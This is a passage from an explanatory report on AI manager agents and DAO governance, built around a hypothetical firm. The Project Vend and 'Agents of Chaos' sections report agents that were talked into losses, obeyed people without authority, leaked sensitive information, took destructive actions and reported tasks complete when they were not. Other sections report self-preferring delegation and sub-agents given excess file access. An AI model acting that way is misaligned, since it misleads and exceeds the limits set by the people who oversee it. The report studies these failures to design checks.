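Birch wins despite having the highest price. If delay cost only $100 a day, Ash would win with a score of $800 against $850. The failure rates have to come from a record that the bidders do not control. If Ash could report its own failure rate and claimed 1 per cent, its score would fall to $810 at the original delay cost and it would win the contract.

With 20 eligible agents, assigning one task by bidding takes up to 42 messages (20 announcements, 20 bids, the award and a report), compared with two for direct assignment. The extra messages are wasteful for an eleven-minute bug fix. Bidding makes more sense for expensive tasks, or where the workers belong to different owners and may refuse, as in AgentCity.

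Neither method guarantees a neutral choice. *DecisionBench* (2026) tested how 11 models delegate across 23,375 tasks and found that models from different vendors showed self-preference in their choices. A formula limits this bias where it uses prices and dates, but if the manager grades its workers' past performance, its grades can bias the failure rates in the formula.

### Limits that shrink on the way down

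Many manager agents can create sub-agents, which could let them bypass their own limits. If Tarnbeck's manager may spend $5,000 without a vote but can create a purchasing agent with a limit of $50,000, the $5,000 limit has no effect. A sub-agent's permissions should therefore be a subset of its manager's, including any permission to create further agents.

Budgets need a stricter rule because, as with split orders, agents that each respect a limit can exceed it together. The manager's grants and its own spending must together stay within its budget. The simplest way to enforce this is for the payment software to deduct each grant from the manager's balance. If the manager has $20,000 for the prototype and grants $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000, it has $2,000 left. The agent that receives $4,000 can pass on at most that amount. The whole tree of agents therefore cannot lose more than $20,000, however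 many layers it has.

Although the rule restricts authority, a sub-agent may still have skills that its manager lacks. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests managers in this situation. The manager can read only text, so it has to create sub-agents to look at images or listen to recordings, and it can give them access only to folders it can access itself. Every manager uses the same fixed set of worker models, so differences in score reflect management. The test has 41 scenarios from fields such as law and medicine, with 258 rounds of questions.

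All twelve models granted sub-agents too much file access. Xiong and colleagues measured the share of permitted files that sub-agents actually opened. The highest share was 49.2 per cent, with Claude Fable 5 as manager, which completed 74.4 per cent of the tasks. Managers did much better at a cruder restriction, with eleven of the twelve withholding editing tools from read-only workers at least 92 per cent of the time. Some excess file access is reasonable, since a manager cannot always predict which files a worker will need, but a sub-agent that misbehaves could open the extra files and do harm. The subset rule limits that harm to what the manager could have done itself, though a careful manager would grant far less access than the rule allows.

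### When a manager helps

A manager uses time and computing power even when it does everything right. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when this is worthwhile by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked it. A decentralised team debated as equals, and a hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between workers. The researchers ran 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

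| Tasks | Single agent's success | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. That work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory,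 which every agent could already see, to another, and used up its budget on messages. Tarnbeck's bug fix resembles the Minecraft task, and the payroll product is closer to the financial analysis.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to worsen results where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold correctly predicted 94 per cent of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The evidence for it is weaker than that figure suggests, because the regression term that tests it directly is no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. Single agents also scored below the threshold on command-line work, yet adding an orchestrator made results much worse. If the pattern holds, better models will reduce the need for managers on any given task, though firms may respond by giving those models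 harder tasks.

The study found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not of how often teams failed. Average success was 46.6 per cent for a single agent, 46.3 per cent with an orchestrator and 37.0 per cent for independent agents, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The checking step still appears useful, because an orchestrator cut the rate at which agents forgot relevant facts to 8.3 per cent, from between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents.

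The token budget was fixed, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to use, and a firm willing to pay for more computing might get better results from teams. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and the largest teams had nine agents. Within that range, coordination grew faster than team size. The fitted curve for reasoning turns is 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development, found that tokens *per agent* were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens rose with every agent added. Neither study supports putting Tarnbeck's 200 agents under one manager.

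### Planning as you go and planning once

Masters and colleagues tested managers on longer projects in a simulator called Manager Agent Gym. Its 20 projects, such as a marketing campaign or a contract negotiation, involve both AI workers and simulated human workers. Three managers based on GPT-5 ran each project five times. One had to take randomly chosen actions, another reasoned about the situation before every action, and the third assigned all tasks at the start and then left the workers alone.

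| Manager | Goals completed | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13.5% | 43.2% |
| Reasons at each step | 31.3% | 58.9% |
| Assigns everything at the start | 50.2% | 47.5% |

The least active manager achieved the most, although the step-by-step manager met more of the constraints. The step-by-step manager was slow, averaging 46.9 hours per project, largely because other tasks had to wait for simulated people to finish theirs. A limit of 100 management actions per project may also have held it back. An organisation that cares about compliance might accept the slower manager, but at this level of performance neither completion nor compliance would be reliable.

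Newer models manage better, and simple rules again have an odd advantage. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems a stream of computing tasks that arrived while earlier ones were still running, all on one machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. With ten tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored only 1.8 percentage points lower than when the same tasks were run one at a time. With twenty, its score fell from 75.5 to 62.5 per cent, and the other four systems lost between 15.7 and 22.7 points.

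Most of the losses came from poor management of the queue. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time and never started 48 per cent of the twenty tasks. Two other systems completed 74.9 and 74.3 per cent of the tasks in the ten-task sets when each task ran alone, but 53.9 and 68.1 per cent when the tasks came in a stream, so how well a system does tasks is a poor guide to how well it manages them. Zhu and colleagues then tried a fixed rule of running two tasks at a time, whatever the workload. It came within four points of the best policy that any agent achieved by itself. Tarnbeck could reasonably write such rules into its software and leave its manager the decisions that a fixed rule cannot settle, such as how to split the payroll calculations.

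### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it dealt with people who wanted discounts, the kind of customer that simulators leave out. Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling goods at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer Claude models, better tools, and shops in New York and London. They also gave it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial concessions.

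The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from the sale. The shop started to make money, but so much changed at once that no one can credit the chief executive with the improvement, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive.

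A manager that makes the same mistakes as its workers adds cost without being much of a check on them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Left alone overnight, they sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence".

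Procedures helped more. Claudius had to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, probably because its job was distinct. Humans sensibly kept control of the payment interface, so Claudius could not buy anything without a person. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed a particular choice. Claudius then announced that a member of staff was now the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

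Similar failures occur outside shops. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, file systems, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Some interactions were friendly and others hostile. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Because the study was designed to find failures, it does not measure how often they occur.

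The most troublesome finding for a manager agent is that some agents reported a task complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A manager that reads only reports would pass the error up as progress, so it needs to run the program, count the files or check the bank balance. It also needs to verify who is giving an order, for example through a signed message, because agents sometimes obeyed someone who only claimed authority confidently.

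### Who decides when the voters approve

Accurate reports matter even more at the level above the manager, where people vote on its proposals. Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied this problem in human firms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the options often does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests are not too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

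Their model has a principal, here Tarnbeck's members, and an agent, here the manager. The members' best project would earn them B. They learn enough to identify it with probability E, and the manager identifies its own preferred project with probability e. If the members approve the manager's choice, they expect to earn αB, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the interests of the two sides agree. Before the cost of studying the options, the members expect:

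value = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B = $500,000, α = 0.6 and e = 0.9, and the members are busy, so E = 0.1. They make an informed choice 10 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of cases they approve the manager's proposal without knowing whether it is the best one, and in the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to act. Their expected value is $293,000. Approval is rational because refusing would earn nothing and choosing blindly might lose money.

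If the members raised E to 0.5 by studying harder, the value would rise to $385,000. In Aghion and Tirole's model the gain is smaller, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding projects. If that lowered e to 0.5, the value would be $325,000. This effect may be weaker with an AI agent, which can prepare options on instruction however often the members reject them. Members therefore probably lose less by checking a manager agent closely than a boss would by closely checking a human subordinate.

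α falls below 1 without any plot by the manager. It may prefer agents from its own vendor, or have the leniency that Cash showed towards customers. It may also simply leave something out. Suppose every member would rather license payroll software for $120,000 than build it for $300,000, but would rather build it than have none. If the manager's proposal offers only building or doing nothing, building wins unanimously, and the vote records everyone's consent to their second choice. The manager also writes the cost estimates, picks the week of the vote, and later reports whether the project worked, which influences the next vote.

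Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and several of them apply to member votes. Overloaded principals learn less about each decision, and urgent decisions get only a brief look. When there are many principals, each may leave the work to the others. In the example with busy members, one member who identified the best project and told the rest would raise the expected value by $207,000, from $293,000 to $500,000. Split equally among 12 members, that gain is about $17,000 each, easily enough to justify a few days' reading, but among 10,000 members it is only about $21 each. A large DAO therefore gives those who draft its proposals more real authority than Tarnbeck gives its manager.

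### Rival proposals and independent reports

Members could avoid relying on one manager by commissioning a second report or letting anyone put a rival proposal to the vote. A rival proposal would solve the licensing problem if someone knew about the licence and had time to write the proposal before the vote closed.

A second agent adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each agent has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking the licence. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9 per cent of the time. But if half of that risk comes from a shared cause, such as the same underlying model or the same incomplete supplier list, both miss it 17.6 per cent of the time. The second agent should run on a different supplier's model and work from the original invoices and logs, since a report based on the manager's summary would repeat its omissions. The members or the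 council should appoint the second agent, because a manager that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

More reports also mean more reading for members, whose overload was the original problem. Someone will probably merge the two reports into a page that members have time to read, and whoever does that gains some of the influence the manager has lost. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose separate answers nobody compared did worse than a single agent on four of the six benchmarks. Those teams were not advising voters, but the result suggests that members should not be given a stack of separate reports and expected to find the contradictions.

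The effects of rivalry between members are less predictable. According to Aghion and Tirole, principals who disagree have more reason to inform themselves and may veto more often, but a subordinate can play them off against each other. At Tarnbeck, a member who wants the money for something else is likely to read the payroll proposal more closely than any neutral reviewer would. But that member's objections may be self-serving, and the others may turn to the manager to settle the argument.

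The reply is partly right, because independent reports and rival proposals make it harder to hide a good option from the voters. But the manager still has considerable influence over what reaches a vote and how members understand it, and neither measure affects the thousands of daily decisions that are never put to a vote. For those decisions, and for large projects after approval, Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, in which the subordinate goes ahead without prior approval and the principal can stop the work later at some cost. Tarnbeck could release the $300,000 in instalments and let the members cancel. If cancelling wasted $40,000, they would cancel only when they expected to save more than that, so they would step in over serious disagreements and let small ones pass.

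Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule a subordinate, but point out that subordinates may not make proposals they expect to be rejected. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, as it is for permission prompts. A better test would be to pick a few proposals at random, have a knowledgeable member draw up the options again from the original records before the vote, and count how often the members then choose something else.

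## Votes, vetoes and delays over budgets and rules

Tarnbeck's members can approve the payroll product and release the money in seven days. At Arbitrum, a spending request takes at least 27 days from the first poll to the payment, and a software change takes at least 42. Arbitrum and the other DAOs compared here have mostly human members, and they provide no evidence of how people would vote on proposals written by a manager agent.

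### From forum post to payment

Arbitrum divides proposals into two types, and whoever submits one has to say which type it is. A constitutional proposal changes the DAO's constitution, installs or modifies software on one of its blockchains, uses the owner's powers over a chain, or authorises a new chain. All other proposals, including requests for money, are non-constitutional. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, which the Arbitrum Foundation publishes, sets out the steps for both.

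Suppose a developer wants a grant from Arbitrum's treasury. She posts a draft on the public forum and takes comments for a week. The next step is a "temperature check", a one-week poll that needs a simple majority but no quorum. Only an address with voting power of at least 500,000 ARB, Arbitrum's token, can start the poll, so she may need a large delegate to start it for her. Both steps are optional, but the guidelines encourage voters to consider rejecting a proposal that skipped the poll or failed it.

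The poll takes place off the blockchain. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, note that such votes are cheaper and easier to use than votes on a blockchain, but a DAO may not honour the result. The binding vote therefore runs through smart contracts. To submit a proposal for that vote, the developer needs an address with at least a million delegated tokens. Buying that many would have cost about $170,000 in December 2025, but other holders can delegate theirs to her for free.

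Voting opens three days after submission. The contract then records how many votes each address has, so tokens bought later carry no votes on this proposal. Since a rule change in 2026, the developer can cancel the proposal during those three days if she finds a mistake. Before the change, the members had to vote it down, which took two weeks.

The vote lasts 14 days. If the proposal reaches its quorum in the last two days, voting continues for two days from that moment, up to a maximum of 16 days. This gives opponents time to respond if a large holder supplies the missing votes in the final hour. The extension does not help if the proposal met its quorum early and one holder reverses the result at the end. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes how Lido, a DAO that manages staked cryptocurrency, deals with late surprises by ending every vote with an objection phase.

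If the grant passes, the contract pays it automatically after three more days. A constitutional proposal waits eight days on Arbitrum. A message then carries the result to Ethereum, which takes at least a week because others can challenge what Arbitrum reports. The proposal then waits a final three days on Ethereum. These delays give users who dislike a change time to withdraw their funds before it takes effect.

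| Step | Constitutional | Non-constitutional |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | 7 days | 7 days |
| Formal submission | 3 days | 3 days |
| Vote | 14 to 16 days | 14 to 16 days |
| Wait on Arbitrum | 8 days | 3 days |
| Message to Ethereum | at least 7 days | none |
| Wait on Ethereum | 3 days | none |
| **Minimum from poll to execution** | **42 days** | **27 days** |

The forum discussion adds another week, and skipping the poll saves one. (One passage of the Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* has non-constitutional proposals skip the three-day wait, but the constitution keeps it, and without it the steps add up to only 24 days.) Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* puts the usual time at about five weeks when all goes well, and often much longer. If waiting costs Tarnbeck $500 a day, as assumed earlier for the payroll product, Arbitrum's timetable would cost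 it $13,500 instead of $3,500. Tarnbeck has little reason to pay that, since its 12 members can talk over lunch.

### Setting a quorum

Arbitrum's members must delegate their tokens, to themselves or to someone else, before they can vote. Until 2026, the DAO calculated its quorum from all "votable" tokens, whether or not they had been delegated. Votable tokens exclude those held by the Arbitrum Foundation, those left unclaimed from the original distribution and any others that their owners have excluded from voting. In late 2025 votable tokens made up a little under half of the total supply, and the quorum was 4.5 per cent of them for constitutional proposals and 3 per cent for other proposals. According to *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, the constitutional quorum was growing by about 54 million tokens a year as tokens from the original distribution unlocked, while the number of delegated tokens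 stayed roughly level. By December 2025 the constitutional quorum was 217 million tokens, and the five most recent constitutional votes had drawn between 213 and 263 million. Another year of growth at that rate would have raised the quorum above the turnout in all five votes.

The members replaced the rule with one based on delegated tokens, which ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) gives as a formula:

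quorum = 0.5 × delegated tokens, but at least 150 million and at most 450 million

For non-constitutional proposals, the multiplier is 0.4 and the limits are 100 million and 300 million tokens. At the time, 348.61 million tokens were delegated, so the quorum was 174.3 million for constitutional proposals and 139.4 million for non-constitutional ones.

Arbitrum counts only votes in favour and abstentions towards these figures, so a vote against can never help a proposal pass. Tarnbeck's quorum counts every token cast, so a vote against can help. In the earlier example, the payroll product has 350,000 tokens in favour and 20,000 against, which leaves it 30,000 short of the quorum. If members with another 30,000 tokens vote against it, it reaches the quorum and passes.

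The new quorum formula drew objections on the forum. One commenter calculated that in September 2025 the 12 largest delegates could meet the spending quorum and the 22 largest could meet the constitutional one. At the new minimum levels, the spending quorum would take only seven delegates and the constitutional one 13. Those minimums apply only if delegation falls much further. At first the spending quorum barely changed, while the constitutional one fell by about a fifth. Supporters replied that an attacker would still have to outvote the honest delegates, though this protection depends on those delegates voting.

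The formula also gives large holders a new way to obstruct proposals. Someone who delegates 100 million tokens and then never votes raises the constitutional quorum by 50 million. A fixed quorum would avoid this problem, but the DAO would be unable to act if enough members lost interest.

### Tokens, people and reputation

Suppose Tarnbeck's founder holds 450,000 of the firm's million tokens, its first engineer holds 150,000, and the other ten staff hold 40,000 each. Suppose also that the firm awards reputation points for finished projects, and that the founder has 20 points, the engineer 80 and the others 10 each. The division of power depends heavily on whether the firm counts tokens or reputation points.

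| Voting rule | Founder | First engineer | Ten others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Square root of tokens | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| One person, one vote | 8% | 8% | 83% |
| Reputation points | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Token voting favours whoever has invested most, and the founder can win with the support of just the engineer or any two others. Defenders of token voting argue that people with more to lose should have more say. The rule is also easy to enforce on a blockchain, because a program can count tokens without identifying their owners.

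Square-root voting reduces the advantage of large holders, but only if nobody can pose as several people. If the founder spread the 450,000 tokens over 45 wallets of 10,000 each, the founder's share would rise from 22 to 65 per cent. Voting by person is even more vulnerable, since each extra wallet would count as another full vote. AI agents raise the same problem if their owners can copy them. Both rules therefore need identity checks, but Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found them in only two of 48 large DAOs. One was Goldfinch, a lending project that lets anyone hold tokens but requires an identity check to vote, and registration there stood at 0.43 per cent.

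Weighting votes by reputation gives more influence to members who have done the work. If members cannot transfer their points, nobody can buy a majority just before a vote. But new members start with almost no influence, and whoever awards the points has a good deal of indirect power over every vote. At Tarnbeck, a manager agent could easily end up in that role, since it already grades the work.

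*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* describes conviction voting, in which a vote gains weight the longer its owner leaves it on a proposal. The proposal passes once the total weight exceeds a threshold. A small group can therefore get a project approved by supporting it for months. Because support takes time to build, the method suits recurring grants better than urgent decisions.

### Turnout and concentration

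Reported DAO turnout varies widely, partly because reports use different denominators. *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*, a report on Arbitrum's forum, gives the number of tokens cast in each DAO's last five proposals as of December 2025. The percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| DAO | Tokens cast | Share of delegated tokens | Share of total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, constitutional | 213–263 million | 59–73% | 2.1–2.6% |
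| Optimism | 46–62 million | 55–74% | 0.9–1.2% |
| ENS | 1.32–1.61 million | 33–40% | 1.3–1.6% |
| Uniswap | 23–52 million | 10–23% | 2.3–5.2% |
| Lido | 51–55 million | not available | 5.1–5.5% |

Voter turnout in Arbitrum looks high as a share of delegated tokens but very low as a share of total supply. The first measure overstates participation because it leaves out everyone who never registered. The second understates it by including tokens that should not vote, because they sit in the treasury or staff have not yet earned them. Even allowing for this, turnout is much lower in DAOs than in ordinary companies. In Tesla's most recent shareholder vote at the time, holders of about 84 per cent of the shares took part.

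Pahari and colleagues used a better denominator, the tokens that holders are free to use. They sampled public DAOs on Ethereum that had the largest treasuries in May 2024 and had held a vote in the previous six months, and they read the balances from the blockchain as of September 2025. In the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered an average of 21 per cent of these tokens. If holders then voted with 60 per cent of the registered tokens, a bare majority would be about 6 per cent of all the tokens that holders were free to use.

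Apathy is only part of the explanation, because many holders keep their tokens on an exchange such as Binance or in lending programs, most of which offer no way to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, more tokens were held there than holders had registered to vote. When Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, members objected that the tokens belonged to its customers, and the outcry forced it to withdraw.

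Voting power is also concentrated. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of it. This figure counts wallets rather than people, so it could understate or overstate concentration: one person may control several of the top ten wallets, while an exchange's wallet may pool the tokens of thousands of customers. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) instead measures decentralisation by blocs of voters, which makes sense if several wallets always vote alike. The paper also warns that large-scale bribery, which most theories of voting can safely ignore, is a realistic threat in DAOs.

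### Locks, silence and a second chamber

A timelock protects members only if somebody reads the approved text and can respond before it takes effect. Arbitrum's users can leave, and its security council can veto a decision. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, set up a two-year council with the power to cancel malicious proposals. Uniswap has no safeguard beyond the vote itself.

Fifteen of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied impose a delay on the voters instead. Members must lock up their tokens before voting, so that nobody can buy a majority, pass a proposal and sell before the price falls. Ten of the 28 attacks on DAOs in a study they cite relied on buying votes in the market. Locking seems to work, as no DAO in their sample that required it had suffered such an attack.

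To discourage anyone from buying control, Curve, an exchange, gives the most votes to members who lock their tokens for four years. Many members instead hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, keeps the votes and gives the member a tradeable substitute. Locking has helped to create controlling voters, with Convex now holding 53 per cent of the voting power at Curve and another intermediary, Aura, holding 65 per cent at Balancer.

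Approval by default, also called optimistic governance, saves time by letting a decision take effect unless enough members object. Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, used this method for a Grants Council budget of 3.89 million of its OP tokens. Objections from 20 per cent of the votable supply would have stopped the budget, but only 0.6 per cent objected. Lido has a similar procedure, called Easy Track, for routine changes with little impact, which go to a full vote if token holders object.

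The 0.6 per cent could mean that members were content or that few of them had looked. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* describes the same trade-off, in which approval by default reduces voter fatigue but also reduces scrutiny of contentious proposals. The rule can also approve a proposal when most of the votes cast are against it. If Tarnbeck set its blocking threshold at 200,000 tokens, for example, a proposal with 150,000 in favour and 180,000 against would take effect. Approval by default is therefore better suited to renewing a budget that members already understand than to a first request for $300,000.

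Optimism also tried a second chamber. Its Token House votes by tokens, while its Citizens' House gave votes to people and organisations that met published criteria, regardless of how many tokens they held. In July 2025, according to *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*, the citizens had one week to veto any upgrade the Token House had just approved. This added a week to the process but let people with different interests check the decision.

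One member replied that the citizens could only react, and deserved a place in the process before the vote. Optimism later brought the two houses together for some decisions. Under the joint procedure in the Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal*, a technical board approved an upgrade and members voted only if they wanted to veto it. On another upgrade, objections stood at 1.97 per cent, and 17 per cent was needed to defeat it.

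In 2026 Optimism decided to pause the Citizens' House. A reply to *Governance Update #12* lists declining participation among the reasons. Members of a chamber whose main power is to block proposals have little to do when proposals are good, and they may have stopped participating by the time a bad one arrives.

### Lido's dual governance

Lido gave a veto to people who already have money at risk. Its users deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and Lido stakes it, which means committing it to help run the network in return for rewards. Each user receives a token called stETH as a receipt, but votes belong to holders of a different token, LDO. Before the veto, LDO holders could approve a change that harmed these users, who had no vote, as The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains.

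Under dual governance, which took effect in 2025, stakers object by locking stETH in a contract. The more they lock, the longer the decision waits. The Lido Analytics workstream's *Dual Governance* gives the settings. A decision normally waits three days. Once objectors have locked 1 per cent of all stETH, the wait becomes at least five days from that moment, and it grows in a straight line to 45 days at 10 per cent:

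days of delay = 5 + 40 × (percentage locked − 1) ÷ 9

Suppose LDO holders approve an upgrade that doubles Lido's fee. Two days later, objectors have locked more than 1 per cent of stETH, and Lido's contracts stop all pending upgrades. By the end of the week, objectors have locked 4 per cent. The formula now sets the delay at 18.3 days, so it runs until about day 20. A three-day warning period follows, during which more stakers can join and prolong the delay. If nobody does, a five-hour window opens around day 23, and the fee rise can go through even though 4 per cent of stETH is still locked against it.

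The objectors have then gained about 20 days but no veto. They could have used the time to negotiate, and LDO holders could have ended the dispute by cancelling the proposal. *Dual Governance mechanism design*, by Lido contributors sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), describes a version in which cancellation removes every pending proposal, so unrelated upgrades would have to start again. After a cancellation, the objectors can take their tokens back if the tokens have been locked for at least five hours.

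If opposition grows past 10 per cent and is still above that level on day 47, 45 days after the first trigger, the dispute becomes a "rage quit". Lido starts converting all the locked stETH back into ether, and LDO holders cannot carry out any decision that the mechanism covers until seven days after the withdrawals are complete. The objectors leave under the old rules, but they must wait at least another 60 days for their ether, or up to 180 if one rage quit follows another.

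Objecting takes a great deal of capital. When Runtime Verification reviewed the design, Lido held about $33 billion, so the first trigger would have required about $330 million and a rage quit $3.3 billion. Objectors do not lose this money, and it keeps earning rewards while it is locked. But small stakers can delay a decision only if many act together within days, and those who hold stETH through an exchange must withdraw it first. The high triggers also make obstruction harder, and Runtime Verification proved that objectors who fall short of a rage quit can delay a decision only for a limited time.

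Two research teams tested the settings before launch. One used software agents to simulate thousands of holders' choices and found that a first trigger between 0.75 and 1.5 per cent worked reliably. The other used game theory and found that the mechanism mostly works against plainly malicious proposals, but could not be sure it would work when a proposal's consequences are unclear. Most real disputes, such as one over a fee, have unclear consequences. The second team also warned that objectors might repeatedly lock and unlock tokens to keep decisions unresolved.

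Dual governance covers upgrades and settings that affect stakers, but not spending from Lido's treasury. Five of the seven members of an emergency committee can abolish the stakers' veto if someone finds a flaw in its code. That power was due to expire in June 2026. A proposal in the mechanism's forum thread, *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, would extend it for a year, partly because AI tools were finding weaknesses in audited code faster than before.

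### Whether the votes confer legitimacy

The case for legitimacy rests on procedure, because people who lose a vote they could see and contest have more reason to accept the result than people who were never asked. A member of Arbitrum knows in advance how a decision will be made, can check the count, and has time to leave before a software change takes effect. Balietti and colleagues contrast this with organisations where a few people decide in private, which weakens accountability and shuts out information that others hold. Participation is also wider than one would guess from the percentages. According to *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, more than 10,000 wallets voted on at least one binding proposal in a year.

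However, few people vote, and those who do are often not the people whom the decision binds. Lido's adoption of dual governance shows both problems. The proposal passed with about 53.6 million LDO in favour and 20,006 against, but those votes came from 5.35 per cent of the tokens, and the quorum was 5 per cent. It would have failed with 3.6 million fewer votes in favour. Stakers, whom the proposal was meant to protect, had no vote on it.

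Low turnout alone does not show that members reject the system. Someone with $50 of tokens may sensibly leave a software upgrade to others and still accept the outcome. Concentrated holdings are a more serious problem, because small holders who know that ten wallets can decide the vote have no reason to take part. Their absence then increases the ten wallets' share of the votes cast. If this explanation is right, turnout should be higher where holdings are more equal, but the turnout figures above cannot test that.

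Defenders of DAOs reply that delegation repairs part of the damage, because members can pick someone better informed than themselves and take their votes back at any time. Delegation helps a DAO reach its quorum, but it can also concentrate voting power. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates held at least five percentage points more voting power than the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs with delegation, delegation made almost no difference to concentration.

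Some of this comes from design choices that a DAO could change. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that Tally, a popular voting site, lists delegates by voting power by default, so new members see the most powerful first. Most DAOs also make each wallet give all its votes to one delegate. The 0x Protocol lets members divide their votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO in Pahari and colleagues' sample where delegation spread power more widely.

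*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses a measure that would help a DAO to notice the problem, the effective number of delegates:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of voting power)

Ten delegates with equal shares give a result of 10. If one delegate has 60 per cent and eight others have 5 per cent each, the result is 2.6, even though there are nine delegates. The same study evaluates delegation by whether the outcome matches what it would have been if everybody had voted. This is a fairer test than turnout, because a few delegates might represent the rest well, but a real DAO can apply it only by asking a sample of the members who did not vote.

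Vetoes address a different problem, which is that a vote can bind people who have no say in it. Lido's veto lets those people object, and leave if LDO holders ignore them. It does not help an LDO holder whom larger holders outvote, and it works only where objectors have something valuable to withdraw. Tarnbeck's customers could threaten to cancel their subscriptions, but its junior staff could not realistically lock up their salaries in protest.

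All these remedies depend on proposals arriving slowly enough for somebody to read them, but a manager agent can draft one in minutes. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) measures voters' workload as the number of proposals per active voter each quarter. With 24 proposals a quarter, the figure for Tarnbeck's 12 members would be two. If its manager agents drafted 600, the figure would rise to 50, but each member would have to read all 600 or trust someone else to do it.

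## AI agents as voters and delegates

Tarnbeck's 12 members could not read 600 proposals a quarter, but an AI agent could read them all in a few hours and either advise each member or cast the votes. Turnout would rise, and small holders might gain influence. The members would have to trust the agent's judgement, however. Researchers have mostly tested such judgement by comparing agents' choices with past votes.

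### Adviser, delegate or member

An agent can act as an adviser, which reads a proposal and recommends a choice, while a human member casts the vote. An agent can also serve as a delegate with standing instructions, such as "oppose any new product that costs more than $200,000". It then votes without asking the member, who can still rewrite the instructions or take the votes back. If a Tarnbeck member went on holiday for a month, a delegate would keep casting that member's votes, but with an adviser they would go unused. In Xu's agentic DAO, the agents are themselves members and vote in their own right rather than on a human's behalf.

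Advice is the least risky use, especially where somebody can check it. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* describes AI systems that flag proposals whose code differs from their written description, and a programmer can then confirm the mismatch. According to NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*, Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that investment advisers could use AI to help them decide how to cast shareholder votes. But Daly, who was speaking personally and not for the commission, added that models that also carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement.

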